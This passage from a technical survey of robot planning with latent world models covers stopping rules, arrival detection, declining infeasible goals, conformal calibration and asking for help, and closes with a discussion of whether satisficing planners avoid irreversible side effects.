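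They attribute 19 of 25 failures on Wall to the search, which seems to contradict the decline described above. Their planner used different settings, such as keeping 10 elites instead of 30, which may explain part of the difference. But both findings can also be true, because a plan through the door may have the lowest predicted distance even when CEM has already narrowed its sampling to plans on the wrong side of the wall. More rounds then only refine those plans. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall, doubling the rounds lowered success from 39% to 28%, while tripling the candidates in each round raised it to 45%.

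Some failures would remain even with perfect predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and used true physical distances. Their planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. A planner that minimizes distance over a short horizon avoids necessary detours, such as moving the gripper into position before a grasp. Latent distance can add to the problem. In Singh's TwoRoom measurements, it falls slightly at long range, so a planner can move away from a distant goal while its score improves.

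Continuing to minimize distance therefore helps when the search has not yet found a good plan, the predictions are accurate enough to recognize one, and a smaller distance at the end of the plan means progress toward the goal. It does harm when prediction errors exceed the remaining differences between plans.

### What a stopping rule would have to observe

A good stopping rule would have to depend on whether a lower predicted distance still leads to a better outcome. Disagreement between several predictions for the same plan may indicate that it no longer does. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that stopped the search when disagreement rose 30% above its lowest value so far. On PushT, success fell to 69%, compared with at least 92% without the rule. A stricter limit helped slightly on Cube but did not reach the success rate of a fixed 10 rounds. They also compared the predicted distance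 with the actual result, but the comparison did not reliably distinguish Cube from tasks where longer searches are harmless.

Tian and colleagues tested whether they could tell from the plans themselves when to stop searching. On problems that CEM had already solved, they tried to separate later plans that still worked from those that failed. When they used predicted distance to pick the failing plan from a random pair of one working and one failing plan, they were right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, where guessing would give 50%. None of the other scores they tried exceeded 63%. The predicted final scenes of failing plans looked as realistic as those of working plans, because CEM had selected both for looking realistic.

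Changing what the planner minimizes worked better than stopping it early. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, then penalized plans whose actions didn't match the estimate. When the planner ran all 30 rounds, the penalty raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. Stopping at the best round without it would have reached only 56% and 68%. The penalty is not a safe default, because it brought no significant gain where the final plans already worked well and lowered success on PushT with JEPA-WM from 67% to 52%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead proposes correcting the model by training it on what happens when the planner's actions are carried out.

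Engineers who keep the original model and distance can measure success directly by executing the plan after every round on about 50 problems, as Tian and colleagues suggest. If success levels off, a stall rule can save time. If it peaks and then falls, a fixed limit near the peak is safer. This test is easy to run in a simulator, but with a physical robot someone has to restore the same scene before every attempt. Engineers would also have to repeat the test whenever they change the model, since lower numerical precision alone changed why plans failed on PushT.

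## How an agent decides that it has arrived

In the planning benchmarks described so far, the evaluator ends each trial, so the agent does not have to recognize that it has arrived. The best evidence on agents that decide this for themselves comes from visual navigation, where an agent moves through a building to find a room, an object or the place shown in a photograph. The agent can choose to stop at any step, and a trial succeeds only if it stops in the right place.

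This rule goes back to a 2018 paper by Anderson and colleagues on evaluating navigation agents. According to *Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), that paper suggested that a real-world agent should be aware of its goal and decide for itself when to stop. In Wu and colleagues' simulated houses, an agent that moved at random found the right type of room in 13.0% of trials when the simulator checked for arrival, but in only 1.8% when the agent had to stop by itself. Their best agent's success rate fell from 41.1% to 17.3%.

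### Stopping on a clock

The simplest way to end an attempt is a fixed schedule. For pick-and-place tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC works through three goal images, which show the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place. The planner takes 4 actions toward the first image, 10 toward the second and 4 toward the third. At 16 seconds per planning cycle, the 18 actions take almost five minutes. A schedule needs no tolerance, but it switches goals regardless of what the camera images show. If the gripper misses the cup in the first four actions, the planner still switches to the second image and moves the empty gripper toward the destination.

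*GEMS* (Zhao, Payani and Ding, 2026) uses the remaining time to decide when to aim for the final goal. Until then, its planner generates an intermediate goal up to 15 steps ahead, carries out the actions for it, and generates the next one from the new camera image. An arm that has fallen behind therefore gets a new goal planned from its current position. When 15 steps or fewer remain, the planner switches to the final goal. On the Cube task, with goals 150 steps ahead, GEMS succeeded in 92.8% of trials, compared with 17.8% for a planner that aimed for the final goal throughout.

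However, GEMS must be given the number of steps to the goal. The benchmark can supply this number because it takes the goal image from a recording, but a person who gives a robot a photograph usually can't. The clock determines only which goal the planner aims for, and the trial still ends when the evaluator's test succeeds or the step budget runs out.

### Stopping when the actions become small

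A policy learned from demonstrations will often predict little further movement once the scene matches the goal, so its own actions can indicate arrival. *SAGE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to switch between goal images in long tasks, such as stacking three blocks in a given order. The system keeps the latest predicted actions in a buffer and moves to the next image when they differ by less than a threshold δ, for which the paper gives no value. The arm completed 93 of 120 tasks whose order of steps did not appear in the training data. The switching rule was therefore good enough to get an arm through several stages, although no experiment tested it separately.

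The navigation agent in *WNM-3D* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts its movements in groups of eight. In the last stage of training, a group counts as a stop if its total path is shorter than 15 cm. Otherwise, the agent stops before the first movement that is at most 0.001 m in each of the two directions and turns at most 0.001 radians.

That stage of training also makes the agent cautious about stopping. A stop within 1.5 m of the goal earns a reward of 0.15, while a stop elsewhere incurs a penalty of between 0.75 and 1, depending on the agent's distance from the goal. By themselves, these amounts make stopping worthwhile only if the agent is at least 83% likely to be at the goal. Training rescales the rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide. In unfamiliar buildings, the share of trials in which the agent reached the goal area barely changed during this stage, from 62.8% to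 62.2%, but the success rate rose from 49.7% to 53.5%. The same stage also rewarded better routes, so the penalty for false stops may not account for all of the improvement.

Small actions can also have other causes. A robot that sees no way past a closed door may predict almost no movement and stop there. Conversely, an arm that oscillates around its goal may never produce actions small enough to pass the test.

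### Comparing the view with the goal image

An agent with a goal image can directly compare it with its current view. Lee, Mahmudova and Desingh (2025), in *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance*, did this with a four-legged robot that had to position itself precisely enough for an arm to work. They point out that most navigation benchmarks accept a stop about 1 m from the goal. Anderson and colleagues' protocol, for example, allows twice the width of the agent's body. Lee and colleagues required the robot to stop within 30 cm of the goal position and, in their stricter test, also within 8° of the goal orientation.

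Their policy was supposed to stop by predicting no movement twice in a row, but it did not do so reliably even when the robot was in the right place. They attribute this to the demonstrations, which ended in slightly different positions because the robot cannot reliably make very small movements. They therefore added a rule that overrides the policy. A program outlines the target object in the current image and in the goal image, and the robot stops if two conditions hold:

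- The overlap of the outlines, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is above 0.6.
- The centres of the outlines are less than 25 pixels apart horizontally, in images 640 pixels wide.

The overlap mainly checks the distance to the object. If the object is centred, the overlap stays above 0.6 until the outline shrinks to about 77% of its goal width and height, which happens when the camera is about 29% too far away. The second condition checks the direction. Without it, an object 200 pixels wide could be almost 50 pixels off to the side and still pass.

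With this rule, the robot met the stricter test in 94% of trials with the chair from its training and in about 75% with other chairs. The same two thresholds worked for suitcases (91%) but less well for drawer organizers (60%). The rule ignores the background, unlike a latent distance computed over the whole image. But it depends on good outlines, and the robot failed every trial in one dimly lit scene.

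ViNT and NoMaD, two models for navigating to a photographed place, estimate how many time steps separate the current view from each of several stored photographs along a route. In the public navigation program for both models, when the nearest photograph is less than 3 steps away (the default threshold), the robot heads for the next one. It stops once the program matches its position to the last photograph. A distance in time steps is easier to interpret than a latent distance, and it can be large between two similar-looking places on opposite sides of a wall. But it also depends on how fast the robots in the training data moved.

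A third option is to train a classifier to recognize arrival. *No RL, No Simulation* (Hahn, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on pairs of images from recorded walks through buildings. The network estimates the probability that the goal is in sight, and the goal's direction and distance. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the agent goes to the estimated position and ends the trial without checking again. Wu and colleagues instead used a room-type classifier, which had to be at least 90% confident for three steps in a row before the agent stopped. They found this worked much better than adding a stop action to the policy.

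### Reaching the goal without stopping

*STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent reaches its goal but fails to stop there. The agent receives the name of an object, such as "flower vase", and has up to 500 actions to find one in an unfamiliar simulated home. It succeeds if it stops within 0.25 m of a spot from which the object is clearly visible. The agent learned to imitate an expert that explores until it finds the object, so each demonstration contains many movements but only one stop.

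When the goal was a type of object that had not been a goal in training, the policy came within 0.25 m of such a spot in 76% of trials but succeeded in only 52%. Liu and colleagues then retrained the same model with an extra input, a short text that named the objects in view and gave the true distance to the goal. This version succeeded in 89% of trials.

| Outcome | Camera images only | With true goal information |
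|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal and stopped there | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Reached the goal but stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Reached the goal but never stopped | 536 | 139 |
| Stopped without ever reaching the goal | 507 | 0 |
| Neither reached the goal nor stopped | 205 | 182 |
| All trials | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Without the text, the agent made 690 false stops and missed 719 arrivals. It made both errors in the 183 trials in which it passed the goal and stopped elsewhere. The text eliminated the false stops and most of the missed arrivals. With the text, the agent also reached the goal in 94% of trials, up from 76%, probably in large part because it no longer ended its search at the wrong object. If it had still reached the goal in only 76% of trials, but had stopped there as reliably as it did with the text, its success rate would have risen only to about 73%.

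The 89% is somewhat inflated, because the text came from the same annotations that the evaluator used to judge success. Some objects are unlabeled or mislabeled in these annotations, so an agent can stop at a real flower vase and still fail. An agent that reads the annotations avoids such stops. Liu and colleagues removed the trials with faulty annotations, which left 2,309.

In practice, nobody can give the agent true information about a home it has never seen. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate perception model to write the text from camera images. On the remaining trials, the complete system succeeded in 69.6%, compared with 91.6% when it had the true text. Most of its failures, 509 out of 703, were false stops. In one, the perception model's text placed a book within half a metre when no book was in view, and the agent stopped 13.2 m from the goal. When a single model both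 wrote the text and chose the actions, the success rate was 50.7%, lower than the 63.6% of a policy that used no text.

### Trading false stops for missed arrivals

As with ε, a stricter arrival test causes fewer false stops but more missed arrivals. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *C2Nav*, describe the choice with signal detection theory, a model of how an observer picks out a signal from noise. Suppose a test gives each view a score. Away from the goal the scores average 0, and at the goal they average $d'$, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the agent stops whenever the score exceeds a threshold $c$, then

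$$P(\text{stop at the goal}) = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad P(\text{stop elsewhere}) = \Phi(-c),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$.

With $d' = 2$ and $c = 1$, the agent misses 16% of arrivals and stops falsely at 16% of the other views. Raising $c$ to 2 cuts false stops to about 2% but raises missed arrivals to 50%. Only a test with a higher $d'$, which separates the two kinds of view better, can reduce both errors at once. With $d' = 4$ and $c = 2$, both are about 2%.

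Liu and colleagues' comparison of perception models shows the difference between a more lenient test and a better one. They ran the same policy on text from each of four models, and gave it the true distance whenever a model correctly reported the goal.

| Perception model | Visible goals reported | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without extra training | 83.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 72.9% |
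| Liu and colleagues' trained model | 77.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 81.4% |

Qwen3-VL-4B and GPT-6 Luna reported more of the visible goals than the trained model did, but the agent succeeded less often with them because they also reported objects that were not there. GPT-6 Astra recognized so many more goals that the agent succeeded more often with it than with the trained model. However, Astra needed at least nine seconds per step, while the trained model needed one.

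### Why repeated checks cause false stops

An error rate that sounds small for one check can be large for a whole trip. Suppose a robot checks for arrival after every step, takes 100 steps to reach its goal, and has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check on the way. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets through all 100 checks without a false stop is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

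The robot therefore stops too early on 63% of its trips. To reduce this to 1%, it would need a test that gives only one false alarm in about 10,000 checks.

Checking only every tenth step reduces false stops to about 10% of trips, but the robot may walk past its goal between two checks. The robot could instead stop only after three positive results in a row, as Wu and colleagues' agent does. Three false alarms in a row have a probability of one in a million, so the chance of a false stop during the trip falls to about 0.01%.

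Under the stricter rule, the robot more often fails to stop when it reaches the goal. Suppose the test recognizes the goal 80% of the time and the robot stays near it for five checks before moving on. The robot will almost certainly stop there if it needs only one positive result, but it will stop only 72% of the time if it needs three in a row.

Real errors are rarely independent, because consecutive images look alike. A cabinet that resembles the goal from one position will probably still resemble it a step later, so three positive results in a row are weaker evidence than they would be if errors were independent. For the same reason, 100 checks cause fewer separate false alarms than 100 independent ones would. Engineers can account for both effects by measuring errors over complete runs, as they would when setting ε.

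Hahn and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When their agent chose its route with true distances, replacing a perfect arrival test with the learned network lowered success from 99.9% to 79.4% on the shortest, straightest routes, and from 89.3% to 47.7% on the longest, most winding ones. The network has more chances to make a mistake on longer routes. But it also estimates where the goal is, so errors in that estimate may explain some of the drop.

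### Requiring several signals to agree

Repeating one test does not help much if it makes the same mistake each time. Signals of different kinds are more useful, because they tend to fail in different places. Zheng and colleagues combine three of them in an agent that follows written directions through a building. Near the end of the route, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, helps to judge:

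1. whether the current view matches the last part of the directions,
2. whether the route so far fits the directions,
3. whether the current view fits the destination better than a view from a little earlier.

The agent uses the third comparison only if the first two are inconclusive. It can query the model again with the two views swapped, and does not stop if the answers differ. Measurements can also prevent a stop, for example if the robot has not travelled far enough.

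In the signal detection model, the third question requires no threshold, because the agent only has to choose the better of two views. With $d' = 2$, the choice is correct 92% of the time if one of them shows the goal. But a comparison, like a minimizing planner, always selects one, even if both views are far from the goal, so the agent needs the other signals to decide whether the better view is good enough.

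In 100 trials, the full system came within 3 m of the destination 41 times and succeeded 31 times. When the model used only a single view to detect arrival, the agent got that close 28 times and succeeded 21 times. In both versions, about three quarters of the trials that got close succeeded, so the single-view version succeeded less often mainly because it got close less often. This suggests that it often stopped too early.

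The case for combining signals is weaker than this comparison suggests. When Zheng and colleagues removed the whole arrival procedure and left only a basic stopping rule, the agent still succeeded in 29 trials, two fewer than the full system. The most useful part of the procedure may be the option to return to a promising place the agent had rejected. If later views count against going on, the agent can walk back and judge the place again. Without this option, it succeeded in 26 trials. An agent that can return to a place it has passed can use a stricter test, because a missed arrival then leads to a detour instead of a failed trial.

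## Declining a goal that no plan gets near enough to

Recognizing arrival only helps an agent that can get to its goal. If someone has locked the door, or the goal photograph shows a different kitchen, the agent should give up, preferably before it moves. A planner with a goal image already has a number that could trigger this, the predicted residual distance of its best plan. In the simplest test, the planner completes its search of $N$ plans and declines the goal if

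$$\min_{i \le N} d_i > \varepsilon,$$

where $d_i$ is again the predicted distance of plan $i$.

The test adds almost no computing time because the search has already calculated every $d_i$, but none of the goal-image planners described so far uses it. Anyone adding it would have to fit ε to predicted distances instead of observed ones.

### Why the residual can mislead

A large residual is a good reason to decline if the goal really is unreachable. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) built a grid game called SwordShieldMonster, in which an agent crosses a field of lava traps to collect a sword and a shield and then fights a monster. The agent cannot put either item down, so once it holds the sword, it can never return to a scene with the sword on the ground and should decline a goal image of that scene.

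The residual is also large if the goal lies beyond the planning horizon. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC limits each action to 13 cm, so a goal 40 cm away takes four actions, but the planner plans only one action ahead.

A poor search can have the same effect. LEAP, one of the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, uses CEM to find a chain of subgoals. Even with 512 candidate chains per round, CEM found much worse chains when it could use more than three subgoals, so the researchers set the limit at three. A goal that needs a longer chain could therefore look out of reach.

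Differences irrelevant to the task, such as the slightly different border and door in Singh's lookalike version of TwoRoom, also add to the residual.

The right response depends on the cause. A longer search helps only if the search was the problem. If the goal is beyond the horizon, the agent has to start moving and replan. The agent could take a few steps, then decline only if the residual stops falling. But latent distance levels off far from the goal, so in TwoRoom the dot could cross much of the arena without any clear change in the residual.

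A small residual can be just as misleading. The failed cube plan described earlier had a predicted distance low enough to pass any reasonable test.

Sometimes the image lacks the information that matters. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without letting the wax get hotter than 72 °C. They estimated that a single colour image removes about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, while an infrared image removes about 80%. A planner that compares colour images could therefore find a small residual even if the wax is far too hot.

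### Estimating feasibility directly

Instead of relying on latent distance, an agent can learn to estimate whether it will get to a goal in the time it has. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network, called an evaluator, to do this for targets that an agent sets itself. Many agents use a learned model to propose subgoals or to imagine the next state, and some of its proposals are impossible. In SwordShieldMonster, a target can be:

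- reachable from the agent's current state,
- nonexistent, such as a picture of the game without an agent in it, or
- real but out of reach from the current state, such as a scene with the sword on the ground when the agent already holds it.

About 3% of the proposed targets did not exist, and about 5% were real but out of reach. If an agent picked three subgoals at random from such proposals, 22% of its chains would contain at least one impossible subgoal. Searching for short routes can raise that percentage, because an impossible subgoal may look like a shortcut.

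Let $D$ be the number of steps until the agent, following its own policy, first reaches the target. The target's feasibility within $\tau$ steps is

$$P(D \le \tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} P(D = t).$$

This probability depends on the agent's skill as well as on the environment. A target that a better policy could reach in time may be infeasible for the policy the agent has.

The evaluator learns from the agent's ordinary steps and needs no labels for feasibility. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it updates its estimate for target $g$ by the rule

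$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g),$$

where $D(s', g)$ is 0 if the agent has arrived and infinite if the episode has ended somewhere else. For an impossible target, the estimate keeps growing because no step ever ends in an arrival.

The evaluator outputs 16 probabilities, one for each possible arrival time. The last also covers later arrivals and targets the agent never reaches. Suppose the evaluator gives a 20% chance of arriving after exactly three steps, 40% after four, and 40% for the last entry. The target's feasibility is then 20% within three steps and 60% within four. The same evaluator therefore works for any time limit up to 15 steps, but it cannot distinguish a target 30 steps away from an impossible one.

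The choice of training examples matters as much as the rule. Ordinary hindsight relabeling uses only targets that the agent reached in the same episode, so the evaluator would never be trained on nonexistent targets and would learn too little about real ones that are out of reach. Zhao and colleagues took half of their targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the agent's own proposals. If the agent picked up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, the evaluator can be trained on a state with only the sword, paired with a target with only the shield. It learns that this target is out of reach because the agent never gets there.

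The evaluator was added to LEAP and to Skipper, another agent that chooses subgoals while it acts. The agents trained on 50 small maps and then played new ones, some with more lava and some with less. Across 20 training runs, both agents chose impossible subgoals less often with the evaluator than without it, and performed better on the new maps. A third agent, Dyna, which learns partly from imagined steps, also improved when it ignored imagined states that the evaluator gave less than a 5% chance of being one step away.

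These tests don't show how well the evaluator would decline a user's goal. Every map had a safe path to the monster, so refusing the task would always have been wrong. When the evaluator rejected a subgoal, the agent could try another. An engineer could give the evaluator the user's goal instead of a subgoal, but would have to train it on the kinds of goals users might set, including impossible ones.

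The evaluator also needs to test whether the agent has reached a goal. In the grid game, it can check whether two states match exactly, but images again raise the problem of choosing a tolerance. When Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images, they found that a fixed radius in latent space worked poorly because the latent's entries vary on different scales. They used the Mahalanobis distance instead, which adjusts for how much the entries normally vary, but did not have enough computing power to produce results.

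A tolerance turns the goal into a set of acceptable scenes. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a target is infeasible only if every scene in the set is infeasible. Loosening the tolerance can therefore make an unreachable goal reachable, but never the reverse.

### Adding reachability to the planner's score

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, built a similar estimate into LeWorldModel, which does plan toward a goal image. Their method, RC-aux, adds a small network that estimates the probability $R$ of getting from one latent to another within a given number of steps. In the training labels, which come from recordings, a frame that appears ten steps after another counts as reachable within 12 steps but not within 6, and frames from other recordings always count as unreachable.

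During planning, RC-aux estimates the probability, at each intermediate point of a plan, that the goal is reachable in the remaining steps, and uses the highest of these probabilities as the plan's $R$. It then multiplies the plan's squared distance to the goal by $1 - \lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\lambda = 0.85$, a plan with a squared distance of 40 and $R = 0.9$ scores 9.4 and is preferred to a plan with a squared distance of 20 and $R = 0.1$, which scores 18.3.

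On Wall, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. The retrained model reached 74.8% with $\lambda = 0$, which is ordinary minimizing, so most of the gain came from the training.

RC-aux never declines a goal. If $R$ is close to 0 for every plan, the scores hardly change and the planner executes the closest plan. An engineer could make it decline when the highest $R$ falls below some threshold, but this would probably cause false refusals, because the labels mark a frame from another recording as unreachable even if the agent could easily get there.

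### Calibrating the threshold

A feasibility estimate, like a residual, needs a cut-off. Conformal prediction sets one from past cases, using the same counting method as for the arrival tolerance, and limits how often one kind of error occurs. Kim and colleagues used it to set the threshold for an arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which is either empty or full of rice. The arm must not spill any rice, so it should refuse to tilt a full bottle too far.

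1. **Score.** A world model predicts the next 16 steps of the planned movement. The score is the highest probability of a spill at any of these steps.
2. **Calibration set.** They tilted a full bottle 50 times until the rice spilled, and recorded the score of the movement that caused each spill.
3. **Quantile.** They chose an error rate of $\alpha = 0.12$. For $n$ cases, the usual formula takes the $k$-th lowest score, where $k = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$ and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 50 cases, this is the sixth-lowest score.
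4. **Decision.** The arm carries out a movement only if its score is below the threshold. Otherwise it switches to a fallback.

By the same ranking argument as for the arrival tolerance, the next spill under the same conditions has a 6 in 51 chance of scoring below the threshold. The arm can therefore be expected to allow just under 12% of the movements that cause spills.

Kim and colleagues calibrated two world models in this way and tested each in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

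| World model's inputs | Threshold | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

With a full bottle, both models came close to the intended 12% error rate. With the camera alone, the arm refused to pour from an empty bottle in 82% of trials, even though doing so is harmless. The camera cannot show whether the bottle is full, and the model gave many spills a low probability, so only a very strict threshold could catch them. Calibration sets only one error rate, and the number of needless refusals depends on the quality of the score.

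The same procedure works with a goal-image planner's predicted residual as the score. The engineer first has to choose whether to limit false refusals, using residuals from reachable goals, or hopeless attempts, using residuals from unreachable ones. Suppose that nine unreachable goals have residuals from 12 to 40, and that the agent may attempt at most 10% of such goals. The formula gives $k = 1$, so the agent declines any goal with a residual of 12 or more. If 30% of reachable goals also have residuals that large, the agent will decline those too. Goal images from recordings are reachable, so the engineer would have to create the unreachable goals, for example by blocking a path.

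All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new case and the calibration cases is equally likely. Unfamiliar goals break this assumption, and they may be the ones for which declining matters most. If the calibration goals all come from one table in one lab, the guarantees don't bound the error rate for a photograph of another kitchen. The agent will decline if the encoder places the photograph far from every scene the agent can produce, but it will go ahead if the encoder places the photograph close to a familiar scene.

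### Aborting midway

An attempt can go wrong after a promising start. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, developed a rule for aborting such attempts and tested it on recorded robot runs. The robots used vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. A VLA has no goal image and therefore no residual, so a small network instead estimates the probability of success after every step, using either the VLA's internal features or its action probabilities.

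The obvious way to train this network is to compare each estimate with the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one and only the last with the outcome. For a run of $T$ steps, the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (f_t - f_{t+1})^2 + (f_T - y)^2,$$

where $f_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose a robot drops a cup and the estimate falls to 0.1. Training then pulls the estimate for the step before the drop toward 0.1, even if the robot was lucky and recovered in that particular run.

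The conformal threshold treats a whole run as one case, which keeps the risk of a false alarm from adding up over the run. The risk would add up if the robot compared each estimate with a fixed threshold, as it does with repeated arrival checks. One group of successful runs provides the average failure score (1 minus the estimate) and its spread at each step. For each run in a second group of successes, the procedure finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds the average, in units of the spread. The $1-\alpha$ quantile of these amounts is $h$, and the threshold at each step is the average plus $h$ times the spread. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a new successful run has a 90% chance of staying below the threshold throughout.

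This guarantee limits how many successful runs the robot aborts, but it doesn't ensure that the robot catches failures. Even a score unrelated to success would satisfy it, and the robot would then abort only about 10% of its failed runs.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured how well the scores separate failures from successes using ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failed run has a higher failure score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50%. They used only the early part of each run, because the simulator ends successful runs early and a long run would reveal that it had failed. On tasks that were not in the training data, temporal-difference learning with a network that has a memory of earlier steps raised ROC-AUC from 57% to 68% on a physical Franka arm and from 65% to 83% for a VLA called π0 in simulation. With a simpler network, the method lowered ROC-AUC from 59% to 51%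 on the arm and from 81% to 72% in simulation.

Even a sensible failure score can rise during a run that ends well. In one simulated task, the robot got stuck at about step 140 while putting a can of soup into a basket, and the score rose. The robot had recovered by about step 275 and later completed the task. A stricter threshold could have ended the run while the robot was stuck.

The scores also did not carry over to a new setting. A network trained on simulated runs reached 54% on a physical WidowX arm, little better than guessing, while networks trained and tested in the same setting reached about 73%, both in simulation and on the arm. Choosing a different threshold would not fix this, because the transferred scores barely separated failures from successes.

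### Asking for help

An agent that doubts its next action can also ask for help and then continue. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan et al., 2026) tested this with VLAs that look up recorded demonstrations similar to the current scene and use them as examples. A second network predicts how far the VLA's next action will be from the one an expert would choose. If the predicted distance exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the expert and carries out the expert's action instead.

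A quantile of past scores is not enough to set this threshold, because each request for help changes what happens next. Liu and colleagues therefore use risk control, running the complete system on held-out episodes with each candidate threshold and counting the failures. They keep a threshold only if a system that failed at the highest rate the user accepts would be very unlikely to produce so few failures. Of the thresholds they keep, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help.

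Suppose the user accepts a failure rate of 20%, and the engineer tries ten thresholds on 200 episodes each. To keep the overall risk of approving a bad threshold below 10%, each must pass a test at the 1% level. If the true failure rate were 20%, the chance of 25 or fewer failures would be about 0.4%, so a threshold with 25 failures passes. The chance of 30 or fewer would be about 4%, so a threshold with 30 failures does not pass, even though its observed failure rate is 15%.

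Liu and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to ask, using a VLA called π0-FAST on four groups of simulated tasks.

| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decisions with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the scene is far from the demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the VLA's action probabilities are spread out | 70.2% | 59.1% |
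| When the predicted action error is large | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The rule based on distance from the demonstrations is the most similar to a residual test, because it compares the encoded camera image with the encoded demonstration images. It led to more requests for help and fewer completed tasks than the rule based on predicted action error. This is only indirect evidence against residual tests, because the rule does not measure distance to a goal. But it does suggest that an unusual-looking scene is a poor sign that the robot needs help.

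Across three VLAs and four groups of tasks, the full system met its target success rate in 11 of 12 cases, but it needed extensive help from an expert. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST asked for help at 66.3% of its decisions, and its success rate rose only from 34.2% to 42.7%. The expert in these tests was another trained policy. A person asked that often would be operating the robot remotely for much of the task.

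The robot can add the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations. In later rounds, it completed more tasks and asked for help less often. But each addition changes how the robot behaves, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold on new episodes after each update.

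## Whether accepting good enough makes an agent more restrained

A tolerance can shorten a search and tell an agent when to stop. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that it would also keep an agent from going to extremes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that agents looking for good strategies instead of the best ones seem less likely to come up with extraordinary ones. For a planner that uses latent distance, the argument has four steps:

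1. A minimizing planner prefers any plan with a smaller distance, however slight the improvement.
2. The last reductions in distance can take disproportionate effort or cause side effects.
3. Under a tolerance, reductions below ε are worth nothing.
4. A satisficing planner therefore has no reason to pursue them.

Suppose a goal photograph shows a cup on a shelf, and someone has since moved a vase in the background. Once the robot has placed the cup, the latent distance is 6, almost all of it due to the vase. A minimizing planner would choose a plan that pushes the vase back, at the risk of knocking it over. A satisficing planner with ε set to 8 would stop, because the distance is already below that threshold.

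The first step of the argument holds for V-JEPA 2-AC, whose energy is only the distance. A planner that also penalizes each movement would forgo a small reduction in distance if the penalty outweighed it. But the penalty covers only what the engineer thought to include, which may leave out damage to the vase.

The third step fails for a planner that uses its whole search budget and then picks the closest acceptable plan, because it still picks a plan at distance 4 over one at distance 6.

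### Irreversible events on the way to a distant goal

Experiments can test whether the second step holds. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) tested planners in four small simulated worlds, each with one kind of irreversible event. The agent scored all 125 possible sequences of three actions by their predicted latent distances to the goal and replanned after every action. A trial failed if an irreversible event occurred or the agent ran out of steps.

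The table gives the failure rates for the farthest goals, which were 40 steps away in Cup and Cliff. The standard encoders are LeWorldModel's and two others, and Sense is Hu's own method.

| World | Irreversible event | Standard encoders | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | A hard push tips the cup over | 38–52% | 0% |
| Cliff | The agent walks off an edge | 41–76% | 1% |
| Sokoban | A box ends up against a wall or in a corner | 29–68% | 4% |
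| Pendulum | A pole falls over | 49–65% | 33% |

In Cup and Cliff, most of the standard encoders' failures were irreversible events, and better predictions would not have prevented them. When Hu replaced the learned predictor with the exact physics, LeWorldModel still failed in 42% of Cliff trials and 54% of Cup trials. Its encoder places the cells on either side of the cliff edge close together, so the shortest route through latent space can lead over the cliff.

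These results show that reducing latent distance can do lasting harm, but the harm came early in the trip. With goals only three steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in at least 96% of trials in every world. A tolerance would not have helped with the distant goals, because at first no plan ends within ε. A planner that fell back on the closest plan would walk off the same edge, and one that declined to act would refuse even the goals with a safe route. Some evidence, such as the falling success of long searches on Wall, suggests that the last reductions can make a plan worse, but the damage there was a failed task, not a side effect.

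Sense makes the agent safer by changing the distance and leaves the minimizing in place. Its encoder learns a directed distance,

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i),$$

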